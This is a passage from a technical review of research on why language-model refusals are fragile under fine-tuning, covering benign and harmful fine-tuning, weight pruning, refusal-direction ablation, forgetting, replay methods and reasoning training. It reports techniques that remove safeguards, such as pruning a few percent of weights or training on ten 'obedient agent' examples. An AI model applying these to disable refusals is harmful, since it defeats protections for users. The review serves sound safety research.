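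Qi and colleagues tried two remedies, the first of which was to train the model on 256 examples in which a reply starts to comply with a harmful request and then switches to a refusal. After this training, the model produced a harmful completion only 4.5% of the time when given 40 tokens of a harmful answer. It also kept more of its refusals when fine-tuned on benign data, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still remove them.

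The second remedy changes the fine-tuning itself. It multiplies the usual gradient for token $t$ by

$$w_t = 2\sigma(\beta_t \Delta_t), \qquad \Delta_t = \log \pi_{\text{chat}}(y_t) - \log \pi_{\text{new}}(y_t)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, $\pi_{\text{chat}}$ is the original chat model and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ is the model in training. At first the two models are identical, so $w_t$ is 1 and training proceeds normally. Suppose the new model then makes a token ten times as likely as it was. With $\beta_t = 2$, the setting for tokens 2 to 5, the weight falls to about 0.02 and learning on that token almost stops. With $\beta_t = 0.1$, the setting for every token after the fifth, the weight is still 0.89.

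After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama's attack success rate was 4.6% with this method and 88.9% without it. After training on a harmless dialogue-summarising task, the rates were 3.2% and 23.4%, and the model learned to summarise nearly as well with the method as without it. The method protects only models whose fine-tuning the developer controls, because an attacker who has the weights can train without it. But the results are good causal evidence for the shallow account, because limiting how much the first five tokens changed preserved most of the refusals.

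### What 100 harmless examples change

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the network's internals and argue that benign fine-tuning leaves a model's representations of harm intact but disrupts how those representations trigger a refusal.

The starting models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, either as released or with extra training on 256 or about 10,000 refusals. Each was then fine-tuned on 100 harmless Alpaca examples, with all weights trained. Attack success was measured on the same 330 harmful instructions that Qi, Zeng and colleagues used. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

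| Model | Extra refusals | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | MMLU, before | MMLU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 6.2% | 75.4% | 68.6% | 55.0% |
| Llama | 256 | 0% | 85.7% | 66.5% | 52.5% |
| Llama | About 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 63.1% | 47.2% |
| Qwen | None | 7.3% | 63.6% | 74.3% | 69.7% |
| Qwen | 256 | 0% | 72.4% | 74.0% | 70.9% |
| Qwen | About 10,000 | 0% | 67.5% | 73.7% | 68.7% |

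The highest attack success rate, 85.7%, comes from a model that also lost 14 points on MMLU, about a third of its margin over guessing, so that run damaged more than refusal. The Qwen result is better evidence that refusal is especially fragile, because the version with 256 extra refusals reached 72.4% attack success and lost only three points on MMLU.

The outcome also depends on whether the training uses LoRA or updates all the weights. Using LoRA instead of full training reduced attack success from 85.7% to 24.5% in the earlier case, and MMLU stayed at 67.5%. Attack success on the released Llama model ended at 2.4%, lower than before training. But LoRA's protection weakened with more data, and attack success on the same Llama model reached 44.8% after 5,000 harmless examples.

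Guo and colleagues also tested whether other skills learned late are as fragile as refusal. They fine-tuned models on science questions (SciQ) or on knowledge from news articles, then on the 100 Alpaca examples. Llama's SciQ accuracy fell from 90.9% to 77.4%, much less than its refusal did, but Llama hadn't learned this skill late, since it scored 92.6% before any SciQ training. Qwen's news score is a fairer comparison because training raised it from 32.1 to 39.4. It fell only to 37.9 after the Alpaca examples, so at least one skill learned late survived much better than refusal.

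Refusal may also be lost because some harmless examples push the weights in the same direction as harmful ones, an explanation called gradient conflict. To test this, the researchers picked the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful data. Fine-tuning the Llama model with 256 extra refusals on these examples gave an attack success rate of 54.2%, compared with 83.0% for random examples. A second selection method gave 61.8% for the same model, but did slightly worse than random selection for the model with 10,000 extra refusals. Conflict seems to affect how much refusal is lost, but avoiding the worst examples does not prevent the loss.

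### Curvature in the last layer

To locate the change, Guo and colleagues estimated curvature separately for each weight matrix. They took 100 harmful requests paired with refusals, computed the gradient $g_i$ of the log-probability of each refusal, and averaged:

$$\hat{F} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^\top$$

The largest eigenvalue of $\hat{F}$ is the curvature in the steepest direction. They did the same for SciQ questions paired with correct answers.

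The curvature for refusal was more concentrated, with 49% of the measured total in the steepest directions, compared with 27% for SciQ. Extra safety training then lowered the peak curvature for refusal about a hundredfold in most layers. After fine-tuning on the 100 harmless examples, the peak rose again in the last layers and kept falling in the middle ones. In one MLP matrix of the final layer, peak curvature rose by a factor of 11.2 for refusal and 1.2 for SciQ.

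Guo and colleagues interpret this as the fragile route from harm to refusal becoming sharp again. But the same numbers could be an effect of lost refusal. If a model can only refuse, with probability $p$, or comply, the gradient of $\log p$ with respect to the refusal score is $1-p$, and $\hat{F}$ depends on its square. When $p$ falls from 0.99 to 0.9, the square rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, so a small loss of confidence in refusing would raise this kind of curvature a hundredfold. Safety training would lower it by raising $p$. SciQ accuracy fell less than refusal did, so one would expect a smaller rise there.

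This objection does not explain why the rise was confined to the last layers, so the rise's location is the more informative result. Measuring curvature after every update would show whether it rises before refusal starts to fail or only afterwards. The models that started with the flattest safety curvature still lost most of their refusals, although they should have been the hardest to damage. Either the changes to the weights were not small or curvature does not capture what makes refusal fragile.

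### Overridden or erased?

Guo and colleagues next used a logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer to see which next token they favour. For each layer $\ell$, they compared the best-scoring refusal word with the best-scoring compliance word:

$$m_\ell = \max_{t \in \text{refusal}} z_\ell(t) - \max_{t \in \text{compliance}} z_\ell(t)$$

where $z_\ell(t)$ is the score of token $t$ at that layer. In the Llama model with 10,000 extra refusals, the margin became positive near the output, so refusal won. After benign fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher.

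This is the best evidence that the new training overrides refusal without erasing it. In the toy model of refusal, the change looks more like a higher threshold $b$ than a weaker connection $a$, because the refusal signal is still present but must be stronger to cause a refusal. However, the read-out used only harmful prompts. If the refusal score rises just as much for harmless prompts, it may reflect a general tendency to start replies with words like "I".

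The activation patching is weaker evidence than it seems. Copying the final layer's activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the refusal margin. But the margin is computed from those activations with only a normalisation and the output matrix in between, so a figure close to 100% was almost guaranteed. Patches at earlier layers had smaller effects, which suggests that later computation matters. However, these patches changed only one token position, and later layers could still draw on unpatched activations elsewhere in the prompt. Copying the weights of the last few layers from the original model, as Zong and colleagues did for whole blocks of layers, would be a more demanding test.

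Refusal also comes back quickly. Training on ten safety examples reduced attack success to 0% after the 100-example runs, and training on 50 did the same after runs with 5,000 harmless examples. Most capability scores barely changed during this retraining, but reading comprehension fell by 11 points in one Llama model and 13 in the matching Qwen model.

Starting the reply with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" lowered attack success without any training, from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama model with 256 extra refusals and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one with 10,000. Guo and colleagues argue that a fixed phrase contains no knowledge about safety, so the model must still have had that knowledge. But Qi, Panda and colleagues got similar results with base models, which had no safety training. Comparing the two Llama models gives stronger evidence that something from the extra safety training survived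 the benign fine-tuning. Both started from the same released model and received the same phrase, but the phrase worked far better in the one with more safety training.

"Overridden" can therefore mean two things, both consistent with refusal recovering quickly. The weaker claim is that the model still recognises harm, an ability it probably learned in pretraining, and only needs a new link between recognising harm and refusing. The stronger claim is that the link built by safety training is still present despite the new behaviour.

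A few results would count against one or both claims:

- A probe for harmfulness might stop working after benign fine-tuning, which would undermine even the weaker claim.
- A model without safety training might learn to refuse from the same ten examples. Fast recovery would then be no evidence that the old link survived. Guo and colleagues did not run this control.
- The repaired model might refuse harmless requests as well, so 0% attack success would not mean a real recovery.
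- The repaired model might refuse using different components from the original. That would suggest a replacement for the old link.

### Where refusal sits in the weights

If refusal depended on a few identifiable weights, developers might protect it by leaving those weights alone. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for such weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat and its 13B version. They gave each weight an importance score,

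$$I(W_{ij}) = \left| W_{ij} \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}} \right|$$

averaged over examples, which estimates how much the loss would change if that weight were zero. They calculated it once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary instructions and answers. Then they removed weights that mattered for the refusals but not for the ordinary answers.

Wei and colleagues removed less than 3% of the weights in the 7B model, which brought attack success close to 100% while average accuracy on six reasoning and reading tests stayed above 50%. The original accuracy was 58% and guessing would score about 38%, so a drop to 50% would remove about two-fifths of the model's margin over guessing. They counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, so garbled text from a damaged model would count too.

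A second experiment avoids most of these problems. The researchers removed a few directions from the output of each weight matrix, rather than single weights. They chose directions that mattered for refusal and were at right angles to those that mattered for ordinary answers. Accuracy stayed at 58%, while attack success rose to 71% on plain requests and to above 90% under two kinds of attack.

When Wei and colleagues removed the weights most important for refusal without sparing those that ordinary answers also needed, accuracy fell to about 35%, no better than guessing. Much of the network used for refusal is therefore shared with other skills, and only a small remainder is specific to refusal. The overlap was smaller in MLP layers than in attention layers, which fits Zong and colleagues' finding that copying MLP weights transferred more of the refusal behaviour.

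Freezing the weights most important for safety did little to preserve refusal during fine-tuning. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 50 harmless examples, attack success reached 91%. It still reached 91% with the most safety-relevant 48% of the weights frozen, and 85% with 67% frozen. With only ten examples, freezing 48% of the weights helped more, lowering attack success from 53% to 34%. Benign fine-tuning can evidently do most of its damage without changing the weights that refusal uses. Wei and colleagues suggest that the new training creates pathways around them.

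Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, reached what seems to be the opposite conclusion about whether safety can be isolated. They studied five Llama and Qwen models and looked at how training changes the weights as a whole. First they subtracted each base model's weights from its chat model's and found the $k$ directions in which the weights had changed most. With those directions as the columns of a matrix $U_k$, they could keep only the part of a later update $\Delta$ that lay along them:

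$$\tilde{\Delta} = U_k U_k^\top \Delta$$

The researchers applied this to one update from training on maths and another from training on harmful answers. The directions captured the same share of both updates, whereas directions specific to safety should have captured more of the harmful one. Keeping only these directions preserved more of both the maths improvement and the harmful behaviour than keeping random ones. When the researchers mixed harmful examples into maths data and removed these directions from the resulting update, maths ability and harmfulness fell together. The same pattern appeared with directions from training on safe answers alone.

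Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the main directions of different updates. Harmful training overlapped more with maths training than with reversed safety training, even though reversed safety training also makes a model less safe. The maths and harmful training started from the same chat model, which may explain some of their overlap.

The evidence from activations is weaker. The paper concludes that safety is not linearly separable because harmful and harmless prompts activated largely the same main directions. But two groups can vary along the same direction and still be easy to separate. If every harmful prompt sat at +1 on a line and every harmless one at −1, this measure would show complete overlap, yet a linear probe would separate them perfectly. Probes do separate harmful from harmless prompts in many models, so the result cannot mean that no direction separates them.

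The two papers' findings are mostly compatible. Wei and colleagues looked for the parts of the model that refusal needs and excluded those that other skills also need. Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether the largest changes made by training are specific to safety. Those changes would mainly reflect what safety training shares with learning in general, so they could easily leave out a small part specific to refusal. Both papers also found heavy overlap between safety and other abilities when shared parts were left in.

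Wei and colleagues' results conflict with Ponkshe and colleagues' conclusion if that conclusion is taken to cover every possible subspace. In Wei and colleagues' second experiment, removing a subspace affected refusal but left accuracy unchanged, and both papers tested Llama-2-7B. Neither paper found a part of the network that developers could protect to keep refusal safe from further training. A mechanism that refusal currently depends on may still be easy for new training to bypass.

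### Comparing models at equal task performance

Most of these experiments fix the number of examples or training steps and then measure how much safety declines. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes results hard to compare, because people fine-tune a model to improve it at a task and keep the version that performs best. They argue that safety should be measured on that version.

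They trained four Llama and Qwen chat models with LoRA on tasks with checkable answers, making five passes through the data. Harmful replies to 1,840 unsafe prompts generally became more common during the first two passes and then less common, while task accuracy kept improving. A short run can therefore catch a model at its least safe and before it is much use. These are some of the results for the most accurate version of each model:

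| Model | Task | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after | Harmful replies, before | Harmful replies, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths problems | 45.9% | 68.5% | 5.1% | 6.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Science with reasoning | 48.1% | 74.1% | 5.1% | 3.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Yes/no reading questions | 42.1% | 87.3% | 9.4% | 17.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | Maths problems | 57.7% | 72.8% | 27.0% | 8.5% |
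| Qwen3-4B | Multiple-choice science | 78.2% | 86.9% | 27.0% | 48.7% |

The jump to 48.7% is probably misleading. After training on multiple-choice questions, Qwen often answered unsafe prompts with a single letter, and the automatic judge rated many of those replies unsafe. Results also depended on which set of unsafe prompts was used. After maths training, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original model on one set and less safe on another.

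The results from Guo and colleagues have some of the same problems. Alpaca has no accuracy score to show whether the training achieved anything, and few developers would keep a Llama model that had just lost 14 points on MMLU. Their conclusions also depend on the test. On the 330 harmful instructions, the Llama model trained on 10,000 extra refusals was far less safe after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples than the released version (59.6% attack success against 6.2%). On StrongREJECT, the two were about equally safe, as if the harmless examples had only undone the extra safety training.

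Comparing fine-tuning methods at equal performance can also change which one looks best. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, which adjusts LoRA updates using the difference between a chat model's weights and its base model's. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on maths. The safest SafeLoRA version gave harmful replies 2.5% of the time, but its accuracy was 49.7%, so it had learned very little maths. The most accurate version scored 67.8%, almost the same as ordinary LoRA, and gave harmful replies 3.2% of the time, compared with 6.9% for ordinary LoRA.

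## Forgetting during long or repeated training

Developers often fine-tune a model on thousands of examples, and some train it on several tasks in sequence. If the model stops refusing during this training, an obvious explanation is that it has forgotten how to refuse. Neural networks forget many things when they learn new ones, and researchers studied this long before language models existed. Recent papers have applied their explanations of forgetting, and their methods for preventing it, to refusal.

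### Forgetting and savings

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an earlier skill when a network trains on something else. In a classic 1989 study, McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network sums that add one and then sums that add two. As the network learned the second set, it began to get the first set wrong. Both sets used the same weights, and training on the second set changed those weights without doing anything to preserve the answers to the first.

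A network that gives wrong answers may still retain some of what it learned. Psychologists measure this kind of retention by savings, the reduction in effort when relearning something forgotten. Someone who needed 20 readings to memorise a list and 12 to relearn it has saved 40%. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites several older experiments in which neural networks showed savings. In some, training a network on unrelated associations restored the ones it had forgotten.

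Savings, the faster relearning of something learned before, could explain why ten examples are often enough to restore refusal. Guo and colleagues did not include a control model learning to refuse for the first time, and without that comparison we can't tell whether savings is the explanation.

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, traced forgetting in image models mainly to the layers nearest the output, while lower layers stayed fairly stable. In 2022, Ramasesh and other colleagues reported that larger pretrained image models forgot less.

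### Protecting important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) tries to prevent forgetting by holding important weights close to their old values. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, based the idea on brains, which make the synapses that matter to an old skill harder to change. EWC adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

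$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ is the value of weight $i$ after training on the old task, $F_i$ is its importance to that task (its entry on the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix), and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty.

Suppose a network has two weights, both at 0 after safety training, and the new task works best with both at 1, so that $\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_1 - 1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_2 - 1)^2$. Let $F_1 = 9$, $F_2 = 0.25$ and $\lambda = 1$. Moving both weights to 1 would incur a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}(9 + 0.25) = 4.625$, nearly all of it from the first weight. The total loss is lowest at $\theta_i = 1/(1 + F_i)$, which is 0.1 for the first weight and 0.8 for the second, and the penalty falls to 0.125. Most of the improvement on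 the new task comes from moving the second weight, which matters less to safety.

There are two reasons to doubt that this would protect refusal. First, $F_i$, like Guo and colleagues' curvature estimates, shrinks as a model assigns higher probability to its refusals, so the penalty would be weak for a model that refuses very reliably unless $\lambda$ was large. Second, new training can weaken refusal by changing the unprotected weights, as seems to have happened when Wei and colleagues froze the weights most important for safety.

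### Knowledge that is hidden rather than lost

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that many apparent losses are "spurious forgetting", in which the model still has the knowledge but fails to apply it. In one experiment, they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it the identity of an absolutely obedient agent. Its rate of safe responses to harmful prompts fell from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten refusals generated by the original model brought the rate back to about 99%.

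Their main experiment used facts about invented people. A model first read about 100,000 of them and learned to answer questions about them, then trained on 20,000 new people. Its accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps. To check whether the facts were gone, the researchers retrained copies of the model on questions about half of the first group and tested them on the other half. The copy from step 150 scored close to 100%, and the copy from the end of training scored 96%.

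The recovery of birthdays is much better evidence of hidden knowledge than the recovery of refusal. Retraining on one person's birthday cannot teach the model another's, so the model must have kept the facts. But a single reply, such as "I cannot help with that", is correct for every harmful prompt in a refusal test, so a model could learn it afresh from ten examples.

Zheng and colleagues link the loss to the lowest layers, unlike the earlier work on images. Freezing the bottom six layers while training on the ten obedience examples reduced the jailbreak rate from 99.8% to 1.2%, while freezing the bottom three reduced it only to 79.6%. But freezing layers also limits how much a model can learn, so the ten examples may simply have had less effect.

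Palit and colleagues offer an explanation of how facts can disappear and then return. They treat a fact as a link from a key (the subject and the question) to an answer. Questions about different people have the same form, so their keys share a component $\mu$:

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

Here $e_i$ is specific to fact $i$ and $\alpha$ sets how much the keys have in common. As the network trains on new facts, the activations $h$ for every old fact move at approximately the same rate,

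$$\dot{h} = -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}$$

where $\bar{\delta}$ is the average gradient of the loss on the new facts. If the new answers all come from one part of the vocabulary, their gradients agree, and every old fact shifts towards those answers. The old facts keep their positions relative to one another, so the information survives, but wrong answers now score higher than right ones.

The shift can also reverse. These networks rescale their activations to a fixed size, so a large shared shift shrinks the part that distinguishes one fact from another. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with them and training removes it. The model then recovers the old facts without seeing them again. Smaller changes that affect individual facts keep accumulating and cause a slower, lasting loss.

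OLMo 2 1B's recall of old facts collapsed when it was trained on new ones. Recall partly recovered when the new facts were random details about invented people, but not when they were the manufacturers of real products. The type of product partly predicts the type of manufacturer, so the shift shared across the new facts stayed useful. In both cases, removing the largest single direction from each weight update restored recall of most of the old facts, while removing a random direction had no effect.

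Palit and colleagues did not study refusal. If their account applies to refusal, training on helpful answers would shift the model towards answering every prompt, and the shift would stay because it helps with every new example. The ability to refuse would then be hidden but recoverable. But Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmful replies often became less common again after the first two passes through the data, so the shift may not always last. Researchers could test whether refusal is recoverable by removing the largest direction from the weight updates of a model that has lost its refusals.

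### Continual-learning methods applied to refusal

Continual learning is the study of how to train a network on successive tasks without making it forget the earlier ones. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treated refusal as the earlier task. They trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmless requests that look harmful. They then fine-tuned it on maths, Python code or film-review sentiment, using ordinary fine-tuning or one of six continual-learning methods.

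Some of these methods rely on replay, which means reusing a few old examples during the new training. Dark Experience Replay trains the model to keep its original outputs on stored safety examples. A-GEM checks each update against the stored examples and removes any part that would increase the loss on them. Learning without Forgetting uses no safety data and instead keeps the model's final activations on the new task's prompts close to what they were. These are the results for maths and code:

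| Method | Attack success after maths | Maths problems solved | Attack success after code | Code problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| Dark Experience Replay | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |

EWC did poorly, as the two doubts about it suggested. It failed to prevent most of the damage from maths training, and it protected refusal during code training largely by preventing the model from learning to code. Replay worked far better, and 50 stored examples were nearly as good as 250. The damage also depended on the task, as ordinary training on film reviews raised attack success to only 6.2%.

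Learning without Forgetting gives the most interesting result because it preserved refusal without using any harmful prompts. Keeping the model's activations stable on maths problems was apparently enough to keep them stable on harmful requests, but some of the benefit may come from the model learning less maths. The method failed when 20% of the maths data consisted of harmful examples. Attacks then succeeded 55.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Dark Experience Replay.

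The content of the safety examples also matters. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, added different kinds of safety example to 20,000 ordinary instructions and found that refusals of harmful requests worked best. The average harm score (from 0 to 4) fell from 2.37 to 1.48 with 150 random safety examples, and to 1.19 with 150 refusals spread evenly over categories of harm.

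### Three tasks in six orders

Most studies fine-tune a model once. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B chat models on three tasks in succession: completing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. They used all six orders, with 5,000 examples per task, and tested the models on 240 harmful requests.

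Every training order made both models less safe. Average attack success rose from 52.1% to 68.7% in Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% in Llama. Llama's final rate varied widely with the order, from 19.6% to 52.1%. Training on science questions first raised Llama's attack success to only 10.4%, but the orders that ended with science questions had an average final rate of 47.7%. Earlier training seems to leave refusal more vulnerable to later training, even when it has caused only part of the measured rise in attack success.

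Sometimes a later task reversed part of the loss of safety. In one task order, the success rate of attacks on Mistral fell from 72.9% to 57.9% after a final round of training on code, which included no safety examples. This resembles the recovery of old facts in Palit and colleagues' experiments. The drop could also be a side effect of code training, if the model's answers to harmful requests became less useful.

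Ruellan and Benavides-Prado cite a 2024 study by Ung and colleagues, which found that safety suffered more when task training came after safety training than when it came before. Ordinary forgetting would produce this result, because later training has interfered least with whatever the model learned most recently. The finding favours putting safety training last, although that helps only until someone trains the model again.

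However, refusal and performance on the three tasks decayed at different rates. Without replay, the models' scores on the two earlier tasks fell by at most 2.3 points on average from their best level, while attack success rose by 17 points in Mistral and 28 in Llama. The scores use different scales, and the models went through three rounds of training after learning refusal but only one or two after learning the earlier tasks. But a single round of code training alone raised Llama's attack success by 25 points.

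The difference may come from what the models learn from the new data. A model can learn to summarise German news without getting worse at code. But all three tasks train it to answer the user, and none trains it to decline, so every example makes refusal at least slightly less likely. The models' replies to harmless requests that look harmful support this explanation. Llama refused 72.4% of these requests before training on the three tasks and 12.3% afterwards. It had become less likely to refuse requests in general, which corresponds to a higher threshold $b$ in the toy model of refusal.

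### What replay preserves

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also compared two forms of replay, using 350 harmful requests and 150 harmless ones. The first trains the model on supplied refusals of the harmful requests and supplied answers to the harmless ones. The second trains it to match its own original outputs. The table shows averages over three of the orders. Over-refusal is how often the model refused harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

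| Training | Mistral, attack success | Mistral, over-refusal | Llama, attack success | Llama, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tasks | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Supplied responses | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Original outputs | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Only the second form, matching the original outputs, prevents forgetting. It kept both models close to where they started, so Mistral still helped with about half of the harmful requests. Supplied responses amount to new safety training, because they made Mistral far safer than it had ever been. They also made it refuse two-thirds of the borderline harmless requests. Task scores were similar in every case, so they did not reveal these refusals.

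Changes in the refusal direction did not correspond to these changes in behaviour. In Mistral, the direction's cosine similarity to the original was 0.74 without replay, where the model became less safe, and 0.72 with supplied responses, where it became much safer. Matching the original outputs kept the similarity at 0.98.

Ablation suggests that supplied responses also changed how Llama refuses. Removing the refusal direction eliminated 69% of refusals in the original model and 71% after replay of the original outputs. After replay of supplied responses, removing the model's own refusal direction eliminated only 6%. Refusal may have moved to another direction or layer, since the researchers tested only one of each. A model that refuses after retraining has therefore not necessarily recovered its old mechanism.

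### Training that adds reasoning

Training a model to reason step by step often involves thousands of long worked solutions. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 chat models on 10,000 such solutions to maths, code and general problems, none of which contained harmful content. The share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled rose from 10.0% to 20.3% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 13.3% to 25.3% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

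The effect did not meet the study's definition in the 14-billion-parameter version, in two other model families, or in the smallest Qwen model when it was trained on a different maths dataset. But the definition requires safety to fall while reasoning holds up, and some of these runs did not meet it because reasoning got worse, so not all of them are evidence that refusal survives this kind of training.

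In the two affected models, a probe could still separate harmful from harmless requests with 98% accuracy after the training. A second probe, which predicted whether the model would refuse, did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models still recognised harm but no longer acted on it. That may be too strong, because the models still declined to help with most harmful requests. They may now decide whether to refuse while writing out their reasoning, which a probe applied to the prompt would miss.

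To prevent the loss, Zhu and colleagues computed a safety direction $\hat{s}_\ell$ at each layer $\ell$ from pairs of refusals and compliant replies, then penalised movement along it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{|M|}\sum_{\ell \in M} d_\ell^{\,2}, \qquad d_\ell = (h_\ell^{\text{new}} - h_\ell^{\text{old}})\cdot\hat{s}_\ell$$

where $M$ is the set of protected layers and $\gamma$ sets the strength. This brought harmful responses back to 10.0% and 11.3%. In the smaller model, protecting seven layers was not enough, because later layers moved instead, and the researchers had to protect 14. In the larger one, the penalty worked partly by making the model use long reasoning less often. Its accuracy on graduate-level science questions was 31.3%, compared with 35.7% without the penalty, so some of the restored safety came at the expense of what the training was meant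 to teach.

Reasoning can make a model's answers less safe without any change to its weights, so some of the harm associated with reasoning cannot be due to forgetting. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 models, which users can run with or without a reasoning phase on the same weights. Turning reasoning on raised the rate of unsafe answers at all four model sizes, by between 1.7 and 9.1 percentage points, though the smallest increase could be chance.

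Latif and colleagues also tried to restore safety in VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-3B. They used evolution strategies, a method that tests randomly altered copies of a model and moves the weights towards the copies that score best. They added a pull towards the starting weights, much like EWC with every weight equally important. With 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts, unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, close to Qwen2.5-3B's 10.5%, and maths accuracy fell by only half a point. Without the pull, the unsafe response rate was 13.8%. The result comes from one training run, and the same AI judge scored responses in both training and testing. They also did not test adequately for over-refusal.

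Models can supply their own safety training data. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) gave reasoning models harmful requests, each with a statement that it was harmful and that they should refuse. It then used a separate safety model to filter the replies, and fine-tuned each model on its own accepted replies plus its answers to harmless requests. In Qwen3-1.7B, harmful responses on one test fell from 52.7% to 28.7%, while average reasoning accuracy fell only from 64.9% to 64.4%.

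Lee and colleagues see this as a sign that the models had kept a hidden ability to recognise harm. But the instruction revealed which requests were harmful, so the models could write those refusals without recognising harm themselves. The better evidence is that, without the instruction, the retrained Qwen3-1.7B refused only 2.0% of harmless requests that look harmful, compared with 61.6% for the same model after ordinary training on short refusals.

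### Reinforcement learning and distance from the original model

Reinforcement learning may cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two methods in language and robotics models that reached similar performance on a new task, and found that reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities much better. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's outputs on the new task had moved from the original model's, measured by KL divergence.

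The proposed reason is that reinforcement learning strengthens responses the model already produces, so it tends to reach a solution close to the original model. The example responses in supervised fine-tuning can pull the model arbitrarily far from it.

Shenfeld and colleagues' principle seems to hold for refusal, at least within supervised fine-tuning. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ranked 15,000 harmless examples by the size of the gradient each produced, then trained models on 3,000 of them, chosen for high gradients, for moderate gradients or at random.

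| Model | Examples | KL divergence from the original chat model | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | High gradient | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Random | 0.23 | 12.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Moderate gradient | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | High gradient | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 0.11 | 9.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Moderate gradient | 0.06 | 4.9% |

Within each model, refusal declined as the distance increased. The distance does not predict the decline across models, since Llama was less safe at a distance of 0.14 than Qwen was at 0.17. High-gradient examples also moved both models closer to their base models, a tendency that theories of elasticity are meant to explain.

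Bach and colleagues' method may also help honesty. They trained three models on four tasks in succession. Choosing low-gradient rather than moderate-gradient examples gave scores 4 to 8 points higher on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, but task performance was 0.8 to 1.9 points lower.

Evidence on reinforcement learning and refusal is less direct. Latif and colleagues measured unsafe answers on two tests at the released stages of Olmo 3 7B:

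| Model | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Preference training raised the unsafe rate in both versions, and reinforcement learning then lowered it on SORRY-Bench. Reinforcement learning therefore did not remove refusal here, which fits Shenfeld and colleagues' account. But the stages used different data, so this is not a fair comparison of methods.

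The tasks rewarded in training may affect safety as much as the training method does. Latif and colleagues also tested versions of Olmo 3 trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. On SORRY-Bench, the base model's unsafe rate was 39.0%, compared with 10.3% after training on following instructions, 25.7% after code, 35.1% after maths and 55.7% after general tasks. The trained models' rates differed by up to 45 percentage points even though none had earlier safety training to forget.

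## Theories of why late-learned behaviour gives way

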